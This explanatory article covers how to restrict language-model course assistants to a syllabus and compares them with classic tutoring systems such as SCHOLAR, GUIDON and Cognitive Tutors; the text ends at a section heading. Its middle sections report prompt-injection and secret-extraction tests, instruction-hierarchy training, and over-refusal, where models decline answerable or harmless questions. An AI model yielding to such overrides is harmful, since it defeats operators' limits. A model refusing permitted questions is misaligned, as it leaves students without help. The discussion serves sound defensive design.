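# Restricting a Language Model to a Syllabus: Tutoring-System Domain Models and Prompt-Based Limits

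## What it means to restrict a language model to a syllabus

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its training covered nearly every subject people write about, so a model that a school adopts for a programming course will also draft history essays and discuss football. Restricting the model to a syllabus means getting it to teach from the course's own material and decline all other requests. The easiest way to try this is curriculum-constrained prompting, in which someone writes the restriction as an instruction and includes it in the text the model reads.

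Schools already use restricted assistants on a large scale. All public school students in Years 5 to 12 in New South Wales, Australia, have access to *NSWEduChat*, an assistant from the state's Department of Education. It filters content, and its student mode offers guidance and open-ended questions where an ordinary chatbot would give the answer.

Tutoring programs stayed within a subject long before language models existed, and they did it by other means.

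### The parts of a tutoring system

An intelligent tutoring system is a program that gives a learner individual instruction and feedback, usually without a human teacher. *A Comprehensive Review of AI-based Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) lays out the widely accepted design, which has four parts. The domain model represents the subject as facts, rules or constraints the program can compute with. The student model is a running estimate of what the learner has mastered, based on comparing the learner's work with the domain model. The teaching model selects the next step, such as a hint or a new task, and the interface displays it. *An overview of artificial intelligence in computer-assisted language learning* (2025) derives the same structure from the idea that a good teacher needs to know the subject, the student and how to teach.

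A beginner's programming task might be to write a function that checks whether a number is even. The domain model might hold the task, the skills it needs (finding a remainder and comparing two values) and a test that the function returns "true" for 8 and "false" for 7. If a student submits a function that returns "true" for both, the tutoring system runs the test and finds the mismatch. The student model then lowers its estimate of the student's skill at finding remainders, and the teaching model selects a hint about remainders. Other subjects need other forms of domain model. In language learning, the most common is a network of linked items, such as grammar rules.

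Someone has to build a tutoring system's domain model by hand or extract it from data. The tutor can't judge work that the domain model doesn't cover, so its design limits it to that material without a separate restriction.

The design is still in use, sometimes with a language model added. *SCRIPT* (2026) describes a programming tutor at a German university that keeps all four parts. Its domain model contains the tasks and the skills each one requires, and a language model writes the hints.

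### How a course assistant works

A course assistant built on a general model usually has a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and a knowledge base (the approved documents it can search) instead of a domain model. Happe, Fuchß and colleagues (2025) describe their RockStartIT Tutor, a course assistant for students aged about 14 to 16, in *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor*. Their sample course file for the even-number task contains the task, a hint ("Remember the modulo operator %", which gives a remainder), an explanation, and a finished solution under a heading that includes the words "do not show".

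Suppose a student types, "How do I find out whether a number is even?" *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) surveys the standard arrangement, in which the software prepares the documents before the question arrives. It cuts them into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. It then converts the student's question in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest, a step called retrieval. Here it will probably return the hint and the explanation, and quite possibly the solution too, since that is also about even numbers.

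Next, the software joins the system prompt, the passages and the question into one input. From this input, the model generates a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If all goes well, the student receives a question about what is left over after dividing 8 by 2, and then 7 by 2.

In the survey's notation, a model on its own assigns each possible reply *y* to a question *x* a probability, P(*y* | *x*). Adding a retrieved passage *d* makes this P(*y* | *x*, *d*), and adding a system prompt *s* makes it P(*y* | *s*, *x*, *d*). The school supplies only the conditions *s* and *d*, which change how likely each reply is, sometimes enormously, but don't rule out any reply. According to *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), text in the input affects the computation for that one reply but doesn't change the knowledge in the model's weights,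 the numbers fixed by training.

### Three different limits

"Stick to the course" can mean at least three things, and it pays to keep them apart.

A topic limit determines which questions the assistant may answer. For example, the programming assistant declines to write a student's history essay. A source limit determines where the assistant's answers come from. When a student asks about even numbers, the assistant explains only the method in the course files. A teaching limit determines how much help the assistant gives. The student gets a hint about remainders but has to write the function alone.

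OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, gives examples of two of these. In one, an algebra tutor has instructions to give hints rather than full solutions, and a student orders it to ignore them and solve the problem. The correct reply begins with a guiding question. In the other, a user asks a recipe app for sports news. The correct reply steers back to cooking because an off-topic request goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions, even though the developer never wrote a rule against sports.

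An assistant can keep one limit while breaking another. For example, another valid test for evenness checks the number's last binary digit. If no course file mentions this test and the assistant hints at it anyway, the reply is on topic and doesn't give away the solution, but it breaks the source limit because the hint came from the model's general knowledge. An assistant that copies the solution from the retrieved file stays on topic and uses an approved source, but it breaks the teaching limit. The RockStartIT course has a theme of saving bees, so a student could also ask for a honey advertisement using only facts from the course files. An assistant that wrote it would be faithful to its sources but would be doing a task outside its assigned job.

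The source limit is the hardest of the three to check by reading the answers, because a correct sentence about remainders looks the same whether it came from the course file or from training. A tester has to ask about something the model knows but the passages don't cover. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The prompt instructed it to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise to reply that it didn't have enough information. With no passages and permission to use its own knowledge, the model answered correctly 83.7% of the time. With three true but irrelevant passages, it declined in all 147 runs. A sentence in a prompt can evidently enforce a source limit, though the test covered only one model and 37 distinct questions, and no user tried to persuade the model to break it.

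### Why a system prompt influences output without blocking any

The system prompt, the retrieved passages and the student's message all reach the model as one run of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. Attackers used to type commands into web forms and get the database to execute them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which put the user's text in a slot that the database engine never treats as a command. A prompt has no such slot, because the model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and David C thinks prompt injection may never have as complete a fix.

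Developers use special tokens to mark where the operator's message ends and the user's begins, but these tokens are also input, and the model treats the two messages differently only if it has been trained to. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models often gave text from untrusted users the same priority as the system prompt. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank its instructions. When a user's message agreed with the operator's, the training examples showed the model following both. When the two conflicted, the examples showed the reply the model would have given without seeing the user's instruction, or a refusal if there was no other way to proceed. Unrelated questions also counted as conflicts, so a car-sales assistant should not explain the Navier–Stokes equation from fluid mechanics.

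Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI, give the ranking an exact form. The order runs system, developer, user, tool. OpenAI reserves the top rank for its own messages, so a school's standing instructions, which most people still call the system prompt, would hold the developer's rank. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that the instructions of role *i* allow. Going down from the highest rank:

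Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

In the algebra example, the developer's rule allows only replies that omit the full solution. No allowed reply can meet the student's demand for that solution, so the model should disregard the demand. If the student had asked for the hint in Spanish, some allowed replies would have met the request, and the model should have given the hint in Spanish.

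This definition describes good behaviour, but the model does not compute these sets while it writes. Training only makes replies inside the right set more probable. Telling the model in the prompt to follow the ranking is a poor substitute for training. *IHEval* (2025) found that a paragraph instructing models to put the system message first brought no noticeable improvement, though the models it tested are now old.

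Retrieved text ranks lowest under the OpenAI scheme. A tool's output has no authority of its own, so a "do not show" heading in a course file counts only as data unless the system prompt includes an instruction to follow it. The solution may still be in the model's input, a few lines above the student's question.

The trained ranking holds quite well on recent models. Guo and colleagues ran a test much like a school's teaching limit, in which the operator's message contained the secret answer to a mathematics question and the user tried to extract it. Hints were allowed. GPT-5-Mini withheld the answer in 96 to 97% of cases, and in 99% after further training. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model's replies, the same training raised its robustness from 63.8% to 88.2%. A class of teenagers with homework due would probably be harder to resist than the users in the first test and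 easier than those in the second.

Models also fail in ordinary use. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) found that GPT-4o complied with the *Model Spec* on 72% of 596 simple, non-adversarial prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The prompts cover the whole document, not just the ranking, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Models also differ a good deal, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) still reports uneven results across state-of-the-art systems.

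Ranking instructions helps less when none of them conflict. For example, a student who isn't attacking the system might ask about even numbers and get an answer that mentions binary digits, because the model drew on what it knew.

By contrast, a program that stores five hints for the even-number task and prints them in order cannot be prompted to write a history essay, because it can only print those hints. Its author can read every possible output before any student uses it. However, a student with a difficulty the author did not foresee gets hints that don't address it. Mixed designs guarantee only part of what the student sees. In the German university tutor, the domain model fixes the set of tasks, but the wording of a hint is limited only by what the language model can produce.

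### Two ways for a limit to fail

Any limit on what an assistant answers can fail by letting through questions it should decline or by blocking questions it should answer. For topic limits, two rates measure how well the assistant avoids these errors. The out-of-scope refusal rate is the share of questions outside its job that the assistant declines, and the in-scope acceptance rate is the share of permitted questions that it answers. Neither rate means much alone, since an assistant that refuses everything has a perfect out-of-scope refusal rate.

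For source limits, *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured both errors on 27 models, using 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The knowledge base was the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. It could answer 700 of the questions, and the other 300 were about things that first got a wiki page later. The models could also use their own knowledge, which makes the setting looser than a strict source limit, but that knowledge should not have helped with the 300. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides (the answer is 4). Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B gave the made-up answer 8. When given the wiki's passages about other kinds of horse armour, it responded that it didn't know. Retrieval improved this kind of honesty in 38 of the 40 set-ups.

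The opposite error, declining a question that the documents do answer, often begins in the search. For 91% of the 700 answerable questions, the five passages the software retrieved included the one with the answer. For the rest, a model under a strict source limit may have to decline in order to follow its instructions. When Thakur and colleagues tried a prompt that allowed answers only from the passages, models declined many answerable questions. Fasolino saw the same thing on a small scale. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the Llama model named the San Francisco 49ers when it had no passages, but answered that it had insufficient information when it had the wrong ones.

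Training can also make a model refuse some harmless requests, as Wallace and colleagues noticed with theirs. Guo and colleagues explain that a model can score well on tests of keeping passwords secret by learning to refuse whenever a password comes up. They added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. GPT-5-Mini's score on a test of this kind rose from 0.79 to 1.00.

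Which error is worse depends on the setting. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, considers an assistant that explains the settings of a clinical research program and is asked for a diagnosis. Answering is a fault even if the diagnosis is correct, because it may breach the rules that govern the product. A programming course has no comparable regulator, and a tutor that refuses a reasonable question about remainders leaves the student stuck.

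## SCHOLAR and GUIDON, tutors limited to stored knowledge

Early teaching programs were mostly scripts. A teacher typed in text, questions and likely student answers, and the program could use only those. In *AI in CAI* (1970), Carbonell proposed that programs for computer-assisted instruction (CAI) instead store a network of facts, concepts and procedures. A program could use this network to generate its own text and questions and to answer students' questions.

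Carbonell's program, SCHOLAR, taught the geography of South America. Naval Research Reviews (1971) printed the start of a session from 30 April 1970. The student had to complete the sentence "Paraguay is located in" by choosing from Venezuela, the Uruguay River, Europe and South America.

### How SCHOLAR found an answer

SCHOLAR's domain model was a semantic network, which is a set of entries joined by labelled links. Carbonell and Collins (1974) reproduced some of the entries in *Natural Semantics in Artificial Intelligence*. A much smaller network of the same kind might look like this:

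| Entry | Is a | Part of | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | country | South America | capital: Lima; latitude: 0 to 18° south |
| Uruguay | country | South America | language: Spanish; climate: temperate |
| Montevideo | city | Uruguay | |
| São Paulo | city | Brazil | |

Suppose a student asks whether Montevideo is tropical. The entry for Montevideo has nothing about climate, so SCHOLAR follows the "part of" link to Uruguay, where the climate is temperate. Since "temperate" conflicts with "tropical", it prints "No. Montevideo is temperate." The program derives this answer by assuming that a city shares its country's climate. A city doesn't share its country's population, so SCHOLAR lets only certain attributes pass along a "part of" link.

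Each fact also had a number for its importance, with 0 as the most important. Peru's location had a 0 and its latitude had a 4. When a student typed "Tell me something about Peru", the reply included its location but not its latitude.

SCHOLAR needed no rule against other subjects because it could handle only a limited subset of English and its knowledge network had no entry for a topic such as football. To cover another subject, the builders had to supply another knowledge network, as they did for the ARPA computer network and for a text editor.

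### "No" and "I don't know"

SCHOLAR's network about South America left out most facts about the continent. In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975) worked out what SCHOLAR should answer when asked about something missing from the network.

When an item is missing from the stored knowledge, the right answer depends on whether the set it would belong to is closed, meaning complete, or open. A catalogue of Moon rocks lists every rock the astronauts brought back, so if it lists no basalt, it is sensible to answer "no" when asked whether they brought any. But if a geography network has no volcanoes under the United States, "no" would be rash and "I don't know" is better. Whether a set is closed depends on the stored knowledge rather than on the world. Most American adults know the states well enough to be sure that Moldavia isn't one, but they can't rule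 out a small American town of that name. Closed sets are rare, so SCHOLAR's builders marked them, and the program treated all others as open.

To justify a "no" to a question of the form "Is X in relation R to Y?", the search has to meet four conditions:

1. Everything it finds in relation R to Y is different from X.
2. Everything it finds that X has relation R to is different from Y.
3. Any other relation it finds between X and Y is different from R.
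4. The set in condition 1 or the set in condition 2 is complete.

SCHOLAR could answer "no" to the question "Is São Paulo in Chile?" Its memory listed eight Chilean cities, none of them São Paulo. It placed São Paulo in Brazil, which is not Chile, and held no other relation between the two. These facts met conditions 1 to 3, but an empty memory would have met them too, because a search that finds nothing satisfies them automatically. The answer therefore depended on condition 4. Nobody had marked the list of Chilean cities as complete, but the entry for São Paulo gave only one country, and SCHOLAR met the condition by treating a single stored value as the only one.

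This assumption can lead a program to wrong answers even when it uses only its stored facts. Collins and colleagues took it from human conversations. In one, somebody said that Philadelphia was not in New Jersey because it is in Pennsylvania, but there is another Philadelphia in Mississippi, and there may well be one in New Jersey. SCHOLAR rejected Portuguese as the language of Uruguay because the entry listed only Spanish. If the entry for Paraguay had also listed only Spanish, the same reasoning would have produced a false "no" about Guaraní, which most Paraguayans speak.

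When asked "Is São Paulo a port?", SCHOLAR found no basis for answering "no". A port can be a city, São Paulo is a city, and nothing in the network distinguished the two. The program answered that it didn't know and added that São Paulo is a city.

To decide whether Guyana produces rubber, SCHOLAR compared the depth of its information on Guyana's farm products with the prominence of rubber in its entries for Peru and Colombia. The more it had on Guyana, and the more important rubber was to the known producers, the more likely it was that the network would have included Guyanese rubber if it existed. People also reason this way, with mixed results. One person wrongly concluded that Venezuela was the only South American country making money from oil.

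The files of a programming course have gaps as well. Suppose they list eight graded exercises and give one method for testing whether a number is even. If a student asks whether there is an exercise on sorting, and the list is complete and has none, the assistant should answer "no". If the student then asks whether there is another way to test for evenness, "no" would be false, since checking the last binary digit also works. An assistant under a strict source limit should reply that the course material doesn't give another way. The question is still on topic, so the assistant shouldn't give the refusal intended for questions about football.

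A teacher can help by writing "this is the full list of exercises" above the list, much as SCHOLAR's builders marked their closed sets. But the model usually sees only the retrieved passages, and the search can miss relevant ones, as it sometimes did in the *Minecraft* test. If the search returns the teacher's note with only half of the list, the model will probably say, confidently and wrongly, that an exercise from the missing half is not on the list.

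### GUIDON's two sets of rules

GUIDON, a tutor William Clancey developed at Stanford University, took its subject matter from MYCIN, an existing program that advised physicians on infectious diseases. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies knowledge collected from human specialists. According to *Tutoring from MYCIN's Knowledge Base*, GUIDON was the first tutor built on a complex expert system.

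MYCIN had about 450 if-then rules. Clancey gives rule 578 as an example in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, which first appeared in 1979. If the patient has bacterial meningitis and serious burns, and no organisms were visible on the stained culture, then there is evidence of strength 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* may be a cause.

Before a lesson, MYCIN solved the case, and GUIDON received a record of the rules MYCIN had used. This made each case a closed world, since the record contained every fact that could matter to the solution. GUIDON also used only cases from a physician-approved library, which then held just over 100. The student played the consultant, asking for information about the patient and suggesting causes, and GUIDON compared these questions and suggestions with MYCIN's.

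The teaching came from a separate set of rules. In one sample session, the patient has burns and meningitis, and the student asks why the burns matter. GUIDON cites rule 578. The student then types "help". One teaching rule selects the medical rule that just came up, again 578. Another checks what the student still needs in order to apply it. The student has no more facts to ask for, but one intermediate question is unanswered, so GUIDON prints a suggestion to determine the type of infection.

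Both teaching rules refer only to things like "the current goal" and "the number of conditions still open", not to burns or bacteria. Clancey could therefore change the teaching rules without changing the medical knowledge, and could in principle use the same rules with a knowledge base on another subject. A 1964 tutor on infectious diseases had combined teaching and medical knowledge in one branching script.

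GUIDON's teaching rules were, in effect, limits on teaching that the program executed. Some gave the student a conclusion outright and others set a quiz question, depending partly on an estimate of which MYCIN rules the student already knew. An author could read each rule and see when it would apply, which nobody can do with a system prompt sentence such as "give hints only". Even so, early experience showed that the dialogues became tedious and complicated unless the rules limited discussion to selected topics.

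### What MYCIN's rules left out

GUIDON's larger difficulty was in the medical rules. Clancey's 1983 article *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* examines one that forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The rule is correct and is enough for a program that recommends drugs, but a student will want to know the reason, which is that the drug binds in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN didn't represent that chain of causes. Clancey's team could attach notes to rules, such as a paragraph in rule 578 on how bacteria colonise a burn, but MYCIN didn't need them to reach its conclusions.

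Physicians often couldn't supply the reasons either, and when the researchers asked them to justify rules they followed every day, they answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey thought this was because the intermediate steps stay the same from patient to patient, so an expert doesn't need to go through them. A student needs them to remember the rule and to know when to break it. For example, a student who knows that doctors avoid giving young children tetracycline because it stains their teeth can see why to give it to a child who would otherwise die of an infection that only tetracycline can treat.

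The rules also hid the diagnostic strategy. One rule concludes that certain bacteria are likely if, among other conditions, the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition is there only to keep the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Other conditions in the same rule make the program establish meningitis before it looks for particular bacteria. MYCIN represented all these conditions in the same way, so GUIDON could not show a student which were medical evidence and which only controlled the program's procedure.

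When several rules applied to the same goal, MYCIN tried them in the order someone had entered them. A student who asked why one question came before another might have had to accept that as the reason, whereas physicians have reasons for their order, such as considering common causes before rare ones.

Some expertise was never in MYCIN. A physician had to suspect meningitis and order the culture before consulting the program, and a book chapter on *NEOMYCIN* describes that decision as a critical part of what students must learn.

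Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* (1981) describes the rebuilt system of the same name. They reorganised MYCIN's knowledge and wrote the diagnostic strategy as separate, general rules. One such rule is to pursue any unusual causes of a disease, whatever the disease. The work took many hours of consultation with the physicians who had written the original rules.

A course file can have the same fault. It may contain a correct instruction to use the modulo operator but no explanation of why a remainder of zero means a number is even. Under a strict source limit, a student who asks gets no explanation. A general model could easily give one, but only by going beyond the retrieved text.

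### Black boxes, glass boxes and cognitive models

John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared several ways to give a tutor its knowledge in the 1988 chapter "The Expert Module". "Expert module" is another name for the domain model. The chapter also appears in the *Proceedings of the Air Force Forum for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Richardson and Polson, 1989).

A black-box expert produces correct answers, so a tutor can use it to judge a student's work, but its internal computations are unavailable or useless for teaching. Anderson gives the original version of SOPHIE as the classic case. In *SOPHIE*, Brown and Burton describe a program that let students practise finding faults in electronic circuits and ask questions in ordinary English. The program used a general circuit simulator that solved equations. The simulator could establish whether a student's measurement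 was reasonable, but SOPHIE couldn't explain the verdict in detail because people don't find faults by solving large sets of equations. Later versions added a model of cause and effect in the circuit.

A glass-box expert contains knowledge that a human specialist has put into words and that the tutor can inspect. MYCIN is the main example. However, MYCIN searched its rules exhaustively, which isn't how physicians think, so GUIDON had difficulty advising a student on what to do next.

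A cognitive model goes further and simulates how people use their knowledge. Anderson gives the example of a geometry student who wants to prove two triangles congruent by side-angle-side but has established only one pair of equal sides. A tutor with a black-box expert can point out that a pair is missing, while one with human-like reasoning can explain that the triangles share a side and that the student still has to state that this side equals itself. Anderson's own tutors worked this way, using model tracing, which checks each student step against rules for the skill. SCHOLAR also counts as a cognitive model in this scheme, because Carbonell believed its network was close to the structure of human memory.

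In Anderson's view, cognitive models teach best but are the hardest to build. Encoding the subject took more than half of the group's effort in programming and mathematics, and Anderson expected each hour of instruction to need hundreds of hours of analysis. Even so, every existing tutor needed human teachers to cover what it left out. *Steamer*, which trained engineers to run ships' steam plants, contained much about the mathematics of steam but rather little about operating a plant.

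### How far a language model resembles a black-box expert

A language model resembles a black-box expert in that it answers most school questions correctly, but a tutoring program can't simply read teachable rules out of its weights. A school could use a model to check answers, as SOPHIE used its simulator. A school could also copy WEST, a board-game tutor that attached prepared advice to differences between the student's move and the expert's.

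The resemblance is weaker when a student asks for a reason. SOPHIE's simulator produced only electrical values, while a language model will explain the side-angle-side rule, rephrase it in simpler words, and do so in Spanish. The explanation is often what the student needs. But it is also generated text, and may not describe how the model reached its answer or which source it used, so it does little to help a teacher check whether the model kept to its permitted sources.

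The comparison fails on the range of subjects. Anderson's black boxes were narrow, and SOPHIE's simulator dealt only with circuits. A general language model is just as opaque but covers nearly every school subject.

When asked whether São Paulo was a port, SCHOLAR answered that it didn't know, because its network didn't settle the matter. A general language model has learned from its training text that São Paulo lies inland. If a school supplies only SCHOLAR's entries and an instruction to use nothing else, the model should also answer that it doesn't know, and it may do so very reliably, as the Llama model did in Fasolino's test. But the answer is still in the model's weights, and a student may find a wording that brings it out. SCHOLAR could give only facts that its builders had stored or its rules could derive, however a student phrased the question.

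## Cognitive tutors, which check each step against rules for the skill

In 1983 Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon began work on two tutors, one for geometry proofs and one for the programming language LISP. Each contained a program that could solve the exercises in the ways its designers expected students to. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) review the first ten years of this work in *Cognitive Tutors*. Aleven (2010) reports in *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that about 500,000 American students a year were using Cognitive Tutors in mathematics lessons.

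A cognitive tutor's domain model is a set of production rules. The IF part of each rule describes a goal and a situation, and the THEN part gives an action. In Anderson's theory of learning, a skill is a large collection of such rules, which people acquire one by one through practice. The rules therefore serve as both the tutor's knowledge of the subject and a list of what the student should learn.

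### Tracing one equation

Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson (1997), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, give a rule for finishing a linear equation: if the goal is to solve for *x* and the equation has the form *ax* = *c*, divide both sides by *a*. Adding one more correct rule and one error rule makes a tiny tutor for equations like 2*x* + 6 = 14.

| Rule | If the goal is to solve for *x* and the equation has the form | Then write |
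|---|---|---|
| Subtract (correct) | *ax* + *b* = *c* | *ax* = *c* − *b* |
| Divide (correct) | *ax* = *c* | *x* = *c*/*a* |
| Wrong sign (error) | *ax* + *b* = *c* | *ax* = *c* + *b* |

Model tracing repeats the same three operations for every line the student enters:

1. The tutor finds the rules whose IF part fits the current equation. Here Subtract and Wrong sign both fit, with *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *c* = 14. Divide doesn't fit yet because of the 6.
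2. It runs those rules to generate the possible next lines. Subtract gives 2*x* = 8 and Wrong sign gives 2*x* = 20.
3. It compares the student's line with the generated ones.

If the student types 2*x* = 8, the line matches a correct rule and the tutor accepts it. The tutor then repeats the process from 2*x* = 8, where only the Divide rule fits and the only possible next line is *x* = 4. If the student types 2*x* = 20, the line matches the error rule, and the tutor displays the message its author attached to that rule, perhaps "You took 6 away on the left but added it on the right." If the student types 2*x* = 11, no rule produces the line, and the tutor rejects it without an explanation.

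Let G(*s*) be the set of lines the correct rules generate from equation *s*, and E(*s*) the set the error rules generate. A line is a recognised correct step if it belongs to G(*s*), a recognised error if it belongs only to E(*s*), and unrecognised if it belongs to neither. The definition doesn't require a recognised correct step to follow from the equation by valid algebra, so whether it does depends entirely on how well the author chose the rules.

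When a step matches a rule, the tutor also updates the student model. Each correct use of Subtract raises the tutor's estimate of the probability that the student has learned that rule, and the tutor keeps assigning problems until the estimate for every rule in the section is close to 1.

### Steps that happen in the student's head

Some steps happen in the student's head, leaving nothing on the screen for the tutor to compare. In Aleven's example, a student adding 1/6 and 3/8 must first choose a common denominator. One rule covers choosing it and a second covers writing it down, so the tutor searches through chains of rules until one ends in something the student could have typed. If the result doesn't match what the student typed, the tutor undoes that chain and tries the next.

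An entry of 24 matches a chain that begins with the rule for the least common denominator. An entry of 14 matches a chain that begins with the error rule for adding the two denominators, and the student gets a message about that mistake. No chain produces 9, so the tutor marks it wrong.

A student may also choose 48 or 624. No program can list every common multiple, so the rule for this case checks that both 6 and 8 divide the number the student typed, much as the constraints in SQL-Tutor check a finished answer. One rule can therefore cover infinitely many entries, and counting a tutor's rules gives only a rough idea of how much it covers.

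The equation tutor above is less flexible. Each of its rules writes one line, so if a student does both steps mentally and types only *x* = 4, the tutor rejects the correct answer. The author would have to add a rule that does both steps at once.

### How the rules limit the tutor

A student stuck on 2*x* = 8 can ask for help. Corbett and colleagues describe three levels of help: a reminder of the goal, a general description of how to reach it, and the exact action to take. For this equation, the hints might be "You want *x* on its own", "Divide both sides by the number in front of *x*" and "Divide both sides by 2". The tutor's author writes the last hint as a template with a gap for *a* and attaches it to Divide. The tutor then fills in the 2.

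Every hint belongs to a correct rule that applies at that point, so the tutor can't give a hint about a method nobody wrote a rule for. A request for a history essay, like 2*x* = 11, would match no rule.

The rules alone don't supply explanations. Anderson and colleagues describe a stage in building a tutor when it can already mark mistakes and indicate a correct next step but has no text explaining either. Someone then writes the messages, which Anderson's group tried to keep short because students were impatient with long ones. Students learned general concepts from a textbook or a lesson. A student who wanted to know why dividing both sides keeps an equation true might well have had to ask the teacher, much as GUIDON's students could not learn from MYCIN's rules why to avoid tetracycline.

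The last hint gives the step away, so the teaching limit needs another safeguard. The group made progress through the course depend on eventually solving problems without help. A student could click through to the answer on one exercise, but would then face another exercise on the same rule. For classrooms, the group also considered ending the hints before they reveal the exact action, so that the student would have to talk to the teacher.

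Error rules helped students correct mistakes but did not consistently improve what they learned. When the LISP tutor explained a mistake, students corrected it on the first attempt 65% of the time, compared with 38% when it only flagged the mistake. But on the final exam, the students who had received explanations scored 76% and the others 80%, a difference that was not significant. A first study with the geometry tutor also found faster progress but no lasting benefit, though the same researcher later found one after rewriting the messages to fit each problem closely. A missing error rule therefore mostly slows students down, while a missing correct rule is worse because it makes the tutor reject good work.

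### A valid method without a rule

Suppose a student solving 2*x* + 6 = 14 first divides both sides by 2 and types *x* + 3 = 7. This step is correct, and some teachers would prefer it. But none of the three rules generates this line, so the tutor can't distinguish it from an error such as 2*x* = 11.

Tutors word the rejection differently. In Aleven's account, the tutor marks an unmatched step as incorrect. The algebra tutor that Corbett and colleagues describe reports that it doesn't recognise the step, which is more accurate, but the student still can't continue that way. Like SCHOLAR's "no", "incorrect" is justified only if the set is closed, and an author can seldom be sure they have thought of every method.

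The original LISP tutor was especially strict, checking a program almost symbol by symbol as the student typed. If a student made two errors at the same step that the tutor didn't recognise, it supplied the next step of an authored solution with an explanation. A student with a good idea that the authors hadn't anticipated would therefore have ended up writing the authors' program instead.

The tutor required each action to fit a known path partly because working out a student's plan from a long stretch of unrestricted work is computationally very hard. This requirement kept the search small enough to run while the student waited. When an action fitted two plans, the tutor displayed a menu so the student could choose the intended one. The requirement also had a teaching purpose, since Reiser's *Dynamic Student Modelling in an Intelligent Tutor for LISP Programming* lists immediate feedback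 on errors among the tutor's objectives.

Some rejections were deliberate. One exercise involves writing a function that returns the whole numbers from 1 up to a given number, and requires the student to build the list by counting down. Setting the counter to 1 is a reasonable start on a program that counts up, but the tutor redirects a student who does this because the exercise is meant to give practice in counting down. The rules here restrict the student to one technique within one lesson, a much narrower limit than the subject of programming.

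Later versions let students leave the known paths. If a finished program matched no authored solution, the tutor ran it on test cases and accepted it if it worked. Only about 5% of the unrecognised solutions worked. This is good evidence that the rules covered most of the working programs these students were likely to finish. But the students had just read lessons written to teach the authors' methods, and the figure doesn't count good ideas they abandoned halfway.

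Running test cases is a black-box check in Anderson's sense. An equivalent check for equations would test whether the student's line has the same solution as the original. If the original is 2*x* + 6 = 14, the check would accept *x* + 3 = 7. It would also accept 5*x* = 20, which has the right solution but isn't a sensible next step.

Forcing students to fix errors immediately doesn't seem to have been necessary for learning. Anderson and colleagues compared a tutor that required immediate correction, one that flagged errors but let students carry on, and one that gave feedback only on request. Average scores on later tests were 55%, 55% and 58% respectively, against 43% for students who could find out only whether their solution was correct. Students who had to correct errors immediately did finish the exercises fastest.

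### What the rules cost to write

Covering the valid methods takes a lot of rules, even in school mathematics. The first version of the Geometry Cognitive Tutor used about 665 rules for its units on angles, circles and quadrilaterals. The angles unit dealt with 17 theorems, but students could combine them in different ways. One of its easier problems, with two unknown angles where lines cross, had three solutions, and the tutor had to follow all of them. A student could use two theorems in either order, or use one of them twice.

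Aleven, McLaren and colleagues (2009), in *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, collected published estimates that intelligent tutors in general took 200 to 300 hours of development for each hour of teaching. The algebra and geometry tutors took roughly 200. Much of this work was skilled programming.

An example-tracing tutor takes less work to build than a cognitive tutor because its author solves problems instead of writing rules. For 2*x* + 6 = 14, the author enters 2*x* = 8 and then *x* = 4 in the student's interface, while an authoring tool records the steps as a path. The author could then return to the start, enter *x* + 3 = 7 and *x* = 4 as a second path, and add 2*x* = 20 as a marked error. During a lesson, the tutor compares the student's steps with the recorded paths and rejects any step that isn't on one.

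A recording like this covers only one problem, whereas Subtract works for any equation of its form. Authors can make a recording cover more problems by replacing its numbers with variables and filling in a spreadsheet with values for each new problem. One chemistry project produced 35 problems from three templates, and a project on whole-number division produced more than a thousand. Authors can also allow steps in any order or accept a range of values.

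In four larger projects, development took between 48 and 107 hours per hour of teaching. Projects that produced an hour of teaching or less did no better than the old figures, probably because they produced too little to make up for the time spent getting started. Many of the people who built the tutors weren't programmers, and Aleven and colleagues estimate that costs fell by a factor of four to eight when cheaper staff are included. They call the estimates rough. People often reconstructed their hours afterwards, and the older projects were larger and may have gone through more rounds of revision.

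The savings came mostly from making each new type of problem less work to set up. Someone still had to anticipate the methods students would use. The approach suited problems with several steps, and Aleven and colleagues did not intend it for conversation in ordinary language or for subjects that need a large store of facts, so it would not have made SCHOLAR's geography lessons easier to build.

### Learning and the limit

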